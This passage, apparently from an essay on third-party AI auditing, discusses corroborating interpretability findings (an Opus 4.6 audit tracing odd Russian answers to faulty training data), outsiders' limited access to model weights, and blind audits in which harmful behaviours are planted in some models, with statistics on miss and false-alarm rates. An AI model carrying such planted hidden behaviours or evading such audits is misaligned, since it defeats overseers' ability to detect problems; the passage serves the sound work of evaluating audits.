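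Auditors can also corroborate an explanation by intervening or by finding what caused the behaviour. In the audit of Opus 4.6, changing the prompt gave results that supported the descriptions' explanation of the unexpected Russian answers. The faulty training examples were stronger evidence, because even someone who doubted every interpretability tool could inspect them and see that they were faulty.

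Developers carry out nearly all of this work on their own models. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, so outsiders can use them only if the weights are public or the developer grants access. They add that people outside the field often lack the expertise to use these methods. An outside auditor may therefore receive a company's account of its own findings, which has the same conflict of interest as any explanation a company supplies.

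Such an auditor could still test the company's process. A third party could plant harmful behaviours in some models but not others, and ask the company's team to sort them without knowing which are which. Treutlein and colleagues did this inside Anthropic, but their five models, three harmful and two harmless, are too few to estimate the rate of misses or false alarms. A process that caught only 37% of harmful models would catch all three about one time in twenty, and one that wrongly flagged 78% of harmless models would clear both about as often. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%, the team would have to clear 59 harmless models in a row.
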